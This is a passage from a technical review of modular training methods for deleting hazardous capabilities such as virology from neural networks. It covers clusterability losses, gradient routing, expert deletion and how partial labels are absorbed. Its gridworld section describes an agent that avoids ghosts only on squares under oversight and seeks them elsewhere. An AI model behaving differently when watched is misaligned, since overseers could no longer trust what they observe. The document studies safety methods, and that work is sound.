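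The losses on the modules' own classes are also too small for removal. Competition makes a module useful for its classes but not essential. The network's normal accuracy was about 59%. If the deletion test started from that level, the network still recognized a module's own classes about 37% of the time after losing the module, or about 32% for modules in the third layer. Guessing among the 100 classes would give 1%.

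The clusterability loss does better here than the information measure suggests. Its gap is about twice that of the ordinary network in both layers, which seems to conflict with the July revision. One explanation is that the classes were unevenly distributed across clusters. In the second layer, one cluster had 69 of the 100 classes and another had only three. Deleting the small cluster lowered scores by 67 points on its three classes and 12 points on the others, the largest gap in the experiment. A cluster with three classes will tend to have a large gap, because those are the few classes most strongly associated with it. In the third layer, one cluster had 86 classes, so deleting it would not leave a useful network.

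Each module had between 23 and 28 classes with competition, so the gaps under competition do not come from a few extreme cases. But the deletion figures come from one training run per method, so they are weak evidence about which method is better. They are stronger evidence that none of these networks had cleanly removable modules, because every method failed by a wide margin.

A second comparison shows why the modules have to work alone during training. In a control version, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the routing loss but left all modules switched on. Which module was most active still varied with the class, but accuracy fell when they kept only that module after training. The modules had learned to depend on each other, much like the co-adapted neurons that Ghosal and colleagues describe.

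Dividing the first hidden layer also lowered accuracy more than dividing the second or third. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that early features are too general for one module to work without the others. This is another reason to keep a shared core, as GRAM does.

### How separate the wiring has to be

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied the link between structure and function in networks small enough to control completely. They used two modules of 25 neurons, each of which received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and the correct choice depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each module could therefore specialize in its own digit and send the other only that digit's parity, which takes a single bit.

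Inside each module, every neuron connected to every other. Between the modules, only a fraction p of the possible connections existed. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

Q runs from 0, when all the connections between modules exist, to almost 0.5, when nearly none do. Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They trained a small extra network to read each digit from one module's activity, deleted a module and measured the damage, and checked how closely each module's activity followed each digit.

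All three measures gave similar results. Specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which counts as very modular, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. An earlier version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used 100 neurons per module. Two of its three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, at which point fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained.

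These figures allow a rough comparison with the clustered language models. If all connections are equally strong and there are two clusters of the same size, Q equals clusterability minus 0.5. Pythia-70m reached a clusterability of 0.98 with two clusters, which corresponds to a Q of 0.48. That is just below the level at which specialization begins in the digit networks.

The comparison probably makes Pythia look better than it should. The digit networks had few connections between modules, whereas Pythia can keep nearly all of its own at about a seventh of the usual strength. Many weak connections can carry more kinds of information than a few strong ones.

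Béna and Goodman also varied the task and the network to see what else encourages specialization. Three kinds of condition mattered:

- **Separable inputs.** When the two digits were often the same, specialization disappeared, because one digit already revealed a lot about the other. When the modules received letters from two different sets, specialization increased.
- **Scarce resources.** Smaller modules and fewer connections both encouraged specialization.
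- **Architecture.** Modules specialized much more when each saw only its own digit. When both saw both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize both. Combining the modules' outputs before the final answer also helped.

A large language model meets few of these conditions. The clusterability loss lets attention carry information about any word to any cluster, which is closer to the version where both modules received both digits. The clusters are also large, and virology text has much in common with other biology text. Still, Béna and Goodman tested tiny networks with two modules and one kind of task, and they acknowledge that such a simple setup might hide specialization that would appear elsewhere.

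Some evidence from a large model suggests that separable inputs matter there too. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* reports that Arabic was cleanly localized in particular experts but mathematics was not. Masking the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a broader exam, although both samples were small. Arabic differs from English in almost every word, while mathematics shares much of its reasoning with other subjects. Virology is probably more like mathematics in this respect.

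Groups of neurons can also specialize without being wired separately. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks trained to reduce the information shared between groups of neurons. Without a penalty on large weights, the networks' activity was clearly modular (a score of 0.380), but their wiring was barely modular (0.013). Adding the penalty raised the wiring score to 0.088. Deleting a group from such a network could still disrupt the rest, because the groups are still connected to each other.

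### Wrong granularity or wrong regularizer

Golechha and colleagues suggest that their negative result may come from looking for specialization at the wrong granularity or from using the wrong regularizer. In either case, the label-free approach could still work.

The first explanation is plausible because image classes are a human choice. A cluster could specialize in something finer, such as fur or wheels, or something broader, such as animals. Rossigneux and Haroun's modules did follow broad groups, and these tended to split into narrower ones when the researchers trained new networks with 8 and 16 modules. But with the clusterability loss, the information shared by class and cluster stayed at about 3% to 4% of its maximum whether there were 4, 8 or 16 clusters. Specialization in finer features remains possible, but it would help a developer less, since deleting a cluster that detects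 fur would damage the recognition of many animals.

The second explanation has more support. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, modules learned the correct component functions of a task, apart from their scale. But when the modular part of the network was less than two layers deep, the ordinary layers after it sometimes learned part of the functions. Golechha and colleagues clustered only one layer in their early image experiments, which may have left the other layers too free to mix the classes.

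The form of the penalty may also matter. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five related calculations, such as a + b and a × b, and compared different penalties on the weights. An L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, so unneeded connections disappear. An L2 penalty, the sum of their squares, pushes less on a weight as it shrinks.

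Shi and colleagues switched off each weight in turn to see which calculations it affected. They scored specialization by how strongly the influence of the important weights was concentrated on single calculations. In the third layer, the score rose from 0.28 without a penalty to 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty. The L2 penalty produced much less specialization in the later layers. The first layer stayed mostly shared however strong the L1 penalty was.

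The clusterability loss behaves more like L2, because it shrinks connections between clusters in proportion to their size. A version based on absolute values could set many of those connections to zero, which would bring the network closer to the extreme separation that Béna and Goodman found necessary.

These results are still far from demonstrating removal. Shi and colleagues used the known tasks to find the weights that mattered for each calculation, without fixing any clusters in advance, and then tested whether those weights were enough to perform the calculation. They did not delete the weights to see whether the other calculations survived. Deleting one subnetwork would probably damage the others, because they share many weights in the early layers.

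## Can a method without labels single out the chosen capability?

Even if clusters do specialize in different abilities, contrary to the measurements so far, a developer who wants to delete virology needs it to have a cluster to itself and needs to know which cluster that is. Labels applied during training can help with both, but labels applied afterwards can help only with identifying the cluster.

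### Clusters that can trade places

The clusterability loss cannot prefer one address to another. Take a trained network with equal clusters and exchange clusters 1 and 2 in every layer, moving each neuron together with all its connections. The network still computes the same outputs, so the cross-entropy stays the same. Weights inside clusters remain inside clusters, and weights between clusters remain between them, so C stays the same too. Therefore

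cross-entropy − λC has the same value before and after the swap

Swapping clusters 1 and 2 would move virology from one to the other without changing the loss. Random starting weights do not favour either cluster. Over many training runs, virology would therefore end up in each of the k clusters equally often. With four clusters, a developer who decided before training to delete cluster 3 would remove virology a quarter of the time.

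Liu and colleagues describe this symmetry for single neurons, and here it applies to whole clusters. The labelled term A in the combined loss breaks the symmetry. It measures the response to virology outside the reserved cluster, so a swap that moves virology out of that cluster raises the loss.

### Four skills in two clusters, then in four

The grouping problem is different, as a small example shows. A network has four skills: virology, chess, tax law and French. They are equally large, and none of them uses any part of another. If there are two clusters with room for two skills each, the number of possible assignments is

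4! ÷ (2! × 2!) = 6

All six have the same loss:

| Virology shares a cluster with | Virology in cluster 1 | Virology in cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | virology, chess / tax law, French | tax law, French / virology, chess |
| Tax law | virology, tax law / chess, French | chess, French / virology, tax law |
| French | virology, French / chess, tax law | chess, tax law / virology, French |

The columns differ only in the address, and the rows in the grouping. Deleting virology also deletes one harmless skill, whichever assignment training produces. The developer can use a test set to find out which skill that is, but not to separate it from virology.

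If four clusters each have room for one skill, four skills can be assigned to them in 4! = 24 ways. Every assignment puts virology in a cluster of its own, and the assignments differ only in which cluster holds which skill. To find the virology cluster, the developer deletes each cluster in turn, runs a labelled virology test each time, and keeps the deletion that ruins the score. That takes four ablations and no further training. Even with 1,000 clusters, testing each deletion on 200 questions would require only 200,000 answers.

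The address problem therefore takes little work to solve after training, but the grouping problem has to be solved during training. More clusters help with grouping, and some early evidence for this comes from image classifiers. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) deletes each expert's weights in turn and measures the effect on each class. With more experts, the effect of deleting one was, on average, more concentrated on a single class.

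### When skills overlap or are rare

The example assumes that the clusters are interchangeable, that the skills are equally large and independent, and that training puts each skill in a single cluster. If there were eight clusters instead of four, training might split virology between two of them. Testing one cluster at a time could then miss both, because the model might still be able to do virology with either one alone. The developer might have to test all 28 pairs.

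Overlap between skills causes a worse problem. The clusterability loss penalizes connections between clusters, so it favours grouping virology with immunology, which virology draws on, rather than with chess. That grouping makes virology hardest to remove without harming medicine. Adding clusters may not help, because virology and immunology would still need either connections between their clusters or separate copies of what they share.

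A hazard that makes up a tiny share of the data also has little influence on the grouping. Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter experiment used one token of virology for every 400 tokens of general text. Suppose that giving a subject its own cluster lowers the loss on that subject's text by 0.1. A virology cluster would then lower the average loss over all the text by about 0.00025, while a cluster for a subject that makes up a quarter of the text would lower it by 0.025, a hundred times as much. Minimizing the average loss therefore strongly favors giving the cluster to the common subject.

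Rules that balance the use of clusters add to this difficulty. Rossigneux and Haroun's routing loss favours an equal split of the data among modules. With four modules, a subject that makes up 1/400 of the data would have to share its module with many others. It could fill a module by itself only if there were about 400 modules.

### A theorem about hidden factors

The best-known formal result on learning without labels concerns a related problem, that of recovering the separate factors behind unlabelled images, such as an object's shape, size and position. A representation is disentangled if changing one of the true factors changes only one number in the representation. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation of arbitrary unlabelled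 data.

A simple case shows why. A program draws dots on a page. It picks each dot's horizontal position z₁ and vertical position z₂ independently, both from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two diagonal coordinates:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u and v each have variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, their covariance is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and both follow the same bell curve. A program that picked u and v independently would draw the same pattern of dots, so nobody could tell which program drew them, however many dots there were. Yet changing z₁ alone changes both u and v, so a representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other.

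The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many ways of remixing the factors make each new factor depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish the original factors from the remixed ones.

The theorem is relevant to the grouping problem but not to the address problem, because a representation that lists the right factors in a different order still counts as disentangled. In both the theorem and the four-skill example, several decompositions satisfy the objective equally well, so choosing the one a person had in mind requires extra information.

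The analogy is limited because the theorem is about the factors that generated the data, not where a network stores its skills. It does not show that a clusterability loss must fail, because a remixing that leaves the data unchanged could still require different weights and so change C. Removal also requires less than full disentanglement, since a developer only needs one cluster with virology and little else, however the network arranges chess and French.

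In the main reply to their own theorem, Locatello and colleagues point out that real data has structure that a method's assumptions can exploit. These assumptions must both narrow down the solutions a model can find and make those solutions match the way the data arose. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. Language has plenty of usable structure. Subjects differ in vocabulary, and documents tend to keep to one subject, which is the assumption behind EMO's choice of experts.

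But plausible assumptions did not produce reliable results. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six label-free methods, six strengths of regularization and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

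They also found no dependable way to identify the good models without labels. Settings that scored best on one dataset matched or beat randomly chosen settings in only 59% of trials on another, even with the same measure of disentanglement. A developer could use labels to choose among finished models, but training 50 large language models to find one with a good grouping would cost far more than labelling some virology text. The image models were small and used a different kind of loss, so the figures may not apply to language models. Still, anyone who proposes a label-free method should report how much its groupings vary between seeds.

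### Deleting experts by subject after training

The best evidence for choosing after training comes from Monet, a language model that first appeared in December 2024. Its developers, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave each layer 262,144 experts. They saved memory by building each expert from two halves. In one version, there are 512 first halves U and 512 second halves V, and every pair forms an expert:

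expert (i, j) = Vⱼ × f(Uᵢx)

Here x is the input and f is a simple function applied to each neuron. The training loss contains one term that encourages using the experts evenly and another that encourages choosing among them confidently, and neither term uses domain labels.

After training, Park and colleagues used exam questions from 14 subjects to assign experts to subjects. An expert counted as a biology expert if its routing probability for biology was at least twice as high as for any other subject. Deleting the biology experts lowered the biology score by 4.7 percentage points and the health score by 1.9. Scores on the other 12 subjects fell by about 0.3 points on average. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5 points and the biology score by 2.4. The target subjects whose scores fell least were law, by 0.8 points, and a miscellaneous category, by 0.4.

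Programming languages gave clearer results. The measure here is the probability that at least one of 100 attempts at a programming task succeeds, and the changes are in percentage points:

| Experts deleted | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
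| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

These tests follow the label-free approach's recommended procedure, and deletion harmed the chosen ability much more than the others. No experts in OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, met the same criterion for specialization, so Monet's design probably made a difference.

This result is early and falls well short of removal. The Monet models scored between 32% and 40% on the exam as a whole, where guessing gives 25%, so they knew little biology to begin with. The scores were also measured straight after deletion, so they do not show how quickly fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. Each half of an expert is shared by 512 experts, so "deleting" an expert can only mean blocking one pair of halves. The weights stay in the model as parts of other experts, and someone who downloaded the model could unblock the pair.

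Later work in this line has mostly pursued interpretability. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents MoE-X, a language model based on the observation that wide networks with few active neurons tend to have more understandable parts. The online post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures* is a status report from a researcher who is building on Monet and looking for collaborators.

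### What the experts in ordinary models do

Studies of ordinary mixture-of-experts models help explain why Monet needed so many experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained small classifiers on 12 language models to detect 58 concepts from the activity of a few neurons, sometimes only one. Single neurons inside experts indicated concepts more clearly than those in models without experts. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token.

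More selective routing thus seems to produce cleaner units, but these units don't correspond to whole subjects. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting system for scientific papers. Deleting one such expert would not remove a model's virology capability, and deleting every expert that helps with virology papers would also remove the bracket-closer, which physics papers need too.

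Usage counts can mislead a developer too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, compared the most heavily used experts for nine groups of exam subjects in three models. They measured the overlap between two subjects as

overlap = experts on both lists ÷ experts on either list

The average overlap was about 0.87 in each model. Two lists of eight experts that share seven have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of subjects had nearly the same list. Wang and colleagues call these shared experts a "standing committee" and report that they handle reasoning structure and grammar, while less-used experts handle specialist terms. Deleting the experts that virology text uses most would therefore mostly delete general ability.

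Jin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing expert usage on virology with expert usage on general text. But they do not delete the original experts they find this way, because setting them to zero would severely damage general ability. *GRIP* points out that hazardous knowledge is usually stored across several experts, so treating only one would not be enough either.

Searching for neurons instead of experts identifies a domain more precisely. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* also reports how stable its neuron rankings are. For each domain, such as medicine or code, the researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons using 64 documents, then repeated the selection with 64 others. The two selections shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model, while selections from different domains shared 15% to 24%. A small labelled sample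 is therefore enough to find many of the neurons a domain relies on, even when they are spread over many experts.

Only 28% to 40% of the neurons selected for one set of texts were selected for that set alone. Some of this overlap is harmless for removal, because the researchers treated exam questions and longer answers on the same subject as separate sets. But deleting every neuron selected for medicine would also delete neurons that other domains use heavily.

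### Groups that suit the network

A network's groups can also differ from human categories because the groups serve a different purpose. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained networks to compress and redraw 350,000 small sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. A shared first part compressed each sketch, and one of several experts redrew it. In one version the network learned which expert to use, and in the other each of the five categories had its own expert.

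The network redrew sketches more accurately when it learned the groups than when the groups followed the labels. Its error was 15.7 with about seven learned experts and 16.6 with five label-based ones. The extra experts explain some of that difference, but learned routing also did better at most other numbers of experts. The learned groups were easier to tell apart too. A simple classifier predicted a sketch's expert from its compressed code 93.4% of the time, but its category only 85.1% of the time.

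Nikolic and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between the learned groups and the categories, so the two were similar but did not match. Cats drawn as just a face often went to the expert for faces. When 23 experts were active, pencils at different angles went to different experts. A developer who deleted the cat expert to remove cats would miss some of them, and deleting the face expert too would also remove human faces. The shape of the lines matters more for redrawing a sketch than what the sketch depicts. A language model might likewise group virology papers with other laboratory reports because they are written in the same style.

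Wang and Lei ran their SpecDrop test on four kinds of data, and also on comparison networks that use no category labels and weight all branches equally. The table shows how often deleting the assigned branch did the most damage to a category:

| Data | Expected by chance | Without category labels | With category labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 20 categories | 5% | 3% | 68% |
| Photographs, 46 categories | 2% | 3% | 100% |
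| Text, 7 domains | 14% | 6% | 94% |
| Instruction tasks, 20 categories | 5% | 0% | 22% |

The near-chance results without labels are weaker evidence against label-free specialization than they seem. A network could have given every category its own branch and still scored at chance, because training without labels provided no information about which branch the researchers had assigned to each category (the address problem). The individual deletions are more informative. In the comparison network with 46 branches, no single deletion had an effect distinguishable from noise, so a later search would have found nothing. But this network was trained without a clusterability loss or any other pressure to specialize.

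The low figure for instruction tasks shows that labels do not guarantee a good grouping either. Wang and Lei attribute it to categories that do not match the structure of the data. They found a related mismatch in ordinary text, where 56% of 512-token passages contained material from at least two topics when an algorithm sorted the text by meaning. Such mixtures are a problem both for labels on whole passages and for label-free methods that assume a document has one subject.

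### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Choosing the capability after training is most useful for a hazard that nobody could have labelled in time. Monet's toxicity experiment comes close to this situation, because the model's training loss made no reference to toxicity. After training, Park and colleagues measured how strongly each expert's routing scores correlated with the toxicity of the text, and deleted the experts above a threshold. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic output, removing 4% of experts lowered the probability of a toxic continuation from 93% to 77%, with no loss of average performance on ordinary benchmarks. Removing 14% lowered the probability to 56% and average performance from 47.8% to 46.7%. The search therefore found experts that contributed to toxic output, but removing them left much of it in place.

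A new hazard may also be a combination of ordinary skills. Designing an unfamiliar toxin might take organic chemistry, knowledge of protein structure and some programming. Even a perfectly modular network, with a separate cluster for each of these skills, would have no cluster for toxin design. The developer would have to delete one of the skills and lose its harmless uses. Late choice works best for a hazard that is a subject in its own right, with enough text in the training data to have formed a cluster.

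Labels collected after the hazard is discovered can be used for more than searching. The method of Jin and colleagues works on finished models, so it too can be applied after someone has identified the hazard, although it leaves much of the hazardous knowledge in the model. It could be more effective if clustering without labels had already kept the hazard even partly separate.

### Knowledge with two uses

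Even a grouping based on perfect labels cannot separate the hazardous and harmless uses of the same knowledge, so removing that knowledge also impairs the harmless work. For example, a vaccine developer and an attacker both need to know how a virus enters human cells. Deleting the virology cluster takes this fact away from both of them if the network stores it only there, but both keep it if it is stored in the shared core, with or without a copy in the cluster.

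The results of Jin and colleagues give an idea of that cost. After they had deleted the new experts and cleaned up the remaining weights to remove hazardous biology, scores on a general exam fell by between 4.0 and 5.6 percentage points. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss. For Gemma 4, whose overall score fell by 5.6 points, even the lower share implies that the loss on those ten subjects was

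5.6 × 0.57 ÷ 0.15 = about 21 points

On the remaining subjects, the three models lost only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method used labelled hazardous text, so a lack of labels does not explain the damage to neighbouring subjects. Some of that damage may come from imprecise methods, but some probably occurs because the hazardous capability and ordinary medicine rely on some of the same knowledge.

Labels give the developer some control over the compromise, since GRAM lets them set how often the shared core learns from virology text. With a clusterability loss alone, the developer can change the number of clusters or the strength of the penalty, but neither setting is specific to virology. Where the shared knowledge ends up depends on which arrangement gives the lowest loss over all the text, most of which has nothing to do with viruses.

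## How many labels are needed, and how accurate must they be?

Labels let a developer choose both the hazard and its place in the network, but a large training corpus has far more documents than people can read and label. If every virology paper needed a correct label, gradient routing would be no easier to apply than perfect filtering. Its supporters say that partial labels are enough because a network tends to learn unlabelled data in the same place as similar labelled data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

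### How absorption would work

Suppose only some virology papers have labels. Cloud and colleagues propose three steps:

1. The labelled papers train the designated cluster, which develops features that are useful for virology in general.
2. The unlabelled papers train the whole network. The cluster is on at the time, so its features already help with the predictions and reduce the error.
3. The rest of the network has less left to learn from these papers, so it develops few virology features of its own.

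Shilov and colleagues add that the process may reinforce itself, because unlabelled virology papers should produce their strongest updates in the cluster that already handles virology.

A network of two neurons illustrates the idea. Neuron A is the designated cluster and neuron B is the rest of the network. Each has a weight p leading in and a weight q leading out, and contributes p × q to a prediction whose correct value is 1. For a squared error, gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

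change in p is proportional to error × q

change in q is proportional to error × p

All four weights start at 0.1. Labelled papers train only A and raise its weights to 0.9, so A contributes 0.81, B contributes 0.01, and the error is 0.18. On the next unlabelled paper, A's weights change in proportion to 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162 and B's in proportion to 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018, a ninth as much. If training continues in small steps until the error disappears, A contributes 0.99 and B 0.01. Without the labelled papers, each would contribute 0.5.

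This works only if the cluster is on. If A were off during the unlabelled papers, B would face an error of 0.99 and learn the whole task. DEMix has this problem because only one module handles each text. LoRA has it too, because the base model finishes training before any adapter exists.

In the example, the labelled papers come first, but in real training they are mixed with the unlabelled ones. The rest of the network could therefore learn some virology before the cluster becomes better at it.

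### Which steps researchers have measured

The most direct measurement comes from a model with 64 million parameters that Shilov and colleagues trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They used SGTM, their version of gradient routing, to confine Spanish to a designated part of the network. They then gave the trained model new stories without any masks and measured the updates these would cause:

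relative gradient norm = size of the gradient for a group of weights ÷ size of those weights

Spanish stories mainly updated the designated weights, and English stories mainly updated the rest. This fits the idea that Spanish stories would update the designated weights even without labels. But updates to the other weights were similar in size for both languages, and only slightly larger for English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

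The measurement has two other limits. First, the model had trained with perfect labels, so the result describes a separation that already existed, not how one forms when labels are missing. Second, each gradient norm is divided by the size of the weights, so a larger relative norm can come from a smaller gradient. If the designated weights have size 10 and a gradient of size 1, their relative norm is 0.1. If the other weights have size 100 and a gradient of size 5, their relative norm is only 0.05, although their gradient is five times as large.

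Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, argues that a network has "no pressure to duplicate dangerous information" outside the designated part, since it can always use that part. The gradient norms suggest that this claim is too strong. The pressure is probably lower, but the rest of the network still receives updates.

The third step is mostly an inference from how little knowledge remains in models after ablation. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's results with missing labels to absorption, but they list as an open question whether direct investigation would support this explanation. *Selective modularity*, written by people who helped invent gradient routing, also describes the dynamics of absorption as poorly understood.

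### Labels on a few words

Two experiments by Cloud and colleagues used labels that covered only part of a subject. In the first, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California". When the model had to predict that word, they let the gradient in the middle layers flow through only one of the many numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number were other forms of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, none of which they had routed. Changing the number made the model write about California and other states.

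The 300 most closely aligned words also include "Japan", "federal" and "almonds", which shows how far absorption can spread. What counts as similar depends on the network, so absorption may reach further than the developer wants. A virology cluster could absorb some immunology in the same way, and deleting it would then damage the model's knowledge of ordinary medicine.

The second experiment was the virology test in which Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words and word fragments. All the other words in the virology papers trained the network normally. If the method had affected only the routed words, deleting the neurons should have had little lasting effect on the others. The table shows how much the loss rose at each stage:

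| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Hazardous biology without the 20 routed words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Leaving out the routed words barely changes the result, so the neurons had become important for other virology words too. This is encouraging because a list of 20 words takes almost no work to write. But the repair favoured general text, so some of the lasting damage to biology could come from the network's general dependence on these neurons rather than from absorbed knowledge.

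### Labels on some of the documents

Other experiments removed labels from whole documents. In the first, Cloud and colleagues returned to the stories about trees and forests and varied the proportion that had labels. They treated unlabelled forest stories as retain data, both for gradient routing and for the comparison methods.

When any labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, and it kept this advantage after retraining on 64 forest stories. DEMix worked only when every label was present. Otherwise, deleting its forest module improved its predictions of forest stories. That module had learned only from labelled forest stories, while the other module had learned from the unlabelled ones and the much larger set of ordinary stories. The contrast between DEMix and gradient routing supports the claim that absorption requires the designated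 part to be active.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled knowledge escapes, using the bilingual stories. They moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data, trained with SGTM, and deleted the designated part. They also trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This let them calculate

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

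When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, so the leakage was

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 = 0.0067

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from any Spanish the filter misses. The full corpus contained 718 million Spanish tokens, so a filter could miss at most about one in 740 of them and still match this result.

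Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although the designated part kept the same number of neurons and so made up a smaller share of each larger model. These figures may be somewhat too low because Shilov and colleagues measured leakage without the correction for extremely improbable words that they used on Wikipedia. In a separate comparison with this correction, SGTM still had a higher Spanish loss than filtering whenever any Spanish was unlabelled.

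This robustness came with somewhat worse English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. But its English was only about as good as that of a model trained on data with 99% of the Spanish filtered out, measured 80% of the way through that model's training. A developer with such an accurate classifier would therefore lose the benefit of roughly a fifth of the training run in exchange for cleaner removal.

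Shilov and colleagues also mislabelled some English stories as Spanish. Across most combinations of this error and missed Spanish stories, SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering did. It was clearly better at removing Spanish unless the classifier found every Spanish story, and its advantage was especially large when the classifier found 40% to 80% of them. Real classifiers can find a much larger share of their targets. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier found 98%, though with many false alarms.

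Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with realistic domains by training 400-million-parameter models with the labels removed from half of the training data. On unlabelled text, the core and all four modules predicted and learned together. The method needed a different architecture to work well here. The core was 95% as wide as the ordinary model's feed-forward layer, and each module was 1.25% as wide, compared with 10% in the main experiments.

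With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. The removal result was consistent across three training runs and is the best evidence that gradient routing can tolerate missing labels for subjects like virology, but it depends on what filtering and LoRA did with the unlabelled half.

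### One label in a hundred

The experiment with the smallest share of labels used a game. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid of 25 squares by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. One square held a diamond and another a ghost, and reaching either ended the game. The agent was meant to go to the diamond and avoid the ghost. But the trainer could tell which square the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight.

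The agent had one subnetwork for diamonds, one for ghosts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. The agent received the same reward for reaching a diamond or a ghost. When the trainer knew which one the agent had reached, training updated only the matching subnetwork, and the gate learned to favour it. In all other games, training updated everything. After training, Cloud and colleagues set the gate to use only the diamond subnetwork.

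This worked to some extent even when each square had only a 1% chance of being under oversight. At 5%, the agent did about as well as agents trained by two other methods with six times as much oversight. One penalized ghosts whenever the trainer detected them, and its agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and seek out nearby ones elsewhere. The other discarded all games with an unknown outcome, and its agent never learned the intended behaviour below 40% oversight.

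The agent needed both the masks and the gate. When Cloud and colleagues fixed the gate to mix the subnetworks equally, the subnetworks specialized somewhat at first, but on average this faded, so absorption does not always sustain itself. The task was tiny and had only two goals, so a language model may need labels for far more than 1% of its data.

### Random gaps and systematic gaps

In the tests with forest stories, Spanish and GRAM's four domains, the researchers chose at random which data would lose its labels. *Selective modularity* calls random labelling the simplest case for studying absorption. When labels are missing at random, nearly every unlabelled virology paper resembles many labelled ones. But a real classifier makes systematic errors, and might miss most papers about an obscure family of viruses, papers in Chinese, or a dangerous protocol inside a paper about farming.

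Absorption should be weaker for hazardous text that the labels systematically miss, because the designated cluster was never trained on anything like it. A filter would also let all of this text through, so systematic errors do not necessarily make filtering the better method. But tests that remove labels at random probably underestimate the leakage when errors are systematic.

The experiments with California and the 20 virology words are somewhat closer to the real problem, because their labels covered only part of a subject. The game is also somewhat closer, because the agent could see where oversight was missing. But the squares under oversight were still random, so the labelled games included every kind of situation.

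SGTM is also vulnerable to hazardous text that is mislabelled as retain data, because it switches the designated part off for that data. If a classifier confidently marked a virology paper as harmless, the rest of the network would have to learn the paper's content. The tests with artificial errors did not cover this case, because they put all the missed Spanish into the unlabelled data, which trains the whole network. *Selective modularity* gives a similar warning about training the ablated model on imperfectly labelled data. A developer could reduce the risk by using only very safe text, such as sports reports, as labelled retain data, but deleting the designated part might then do more damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

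### What a filter could do with the same labels

The comparisons also put filtering at a disadvantage. Roland and colleagues treated all unlabelled text as general text for filtering and LoRA, so the general models for both methods were trained on half of the virology papers. A developer would more likely train a classifier on the labelled half and use it to screen the other half. If the classifier found 90% of the unlabelled virology, 5% of all the virology would get through instead of 50%.

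Building such a classifier would have been easy in these experiments. Cloud and colleagues defined forest stories by a short list of words, so a text search would have found every unlabelled one. Simple software can tell Spanish from English, and virology papers look very different from most web pages.

Absorption and classification both depend on resemblance to labelled data, so a hazard that is hard to recognize because it looks unlike the labelled examples will also be hard to absorb. Randomly missing labels are therefore a poor stand-in for such hazards, which is the main reason to doubt that the measured advantage over filtering would hold in a fairer test.

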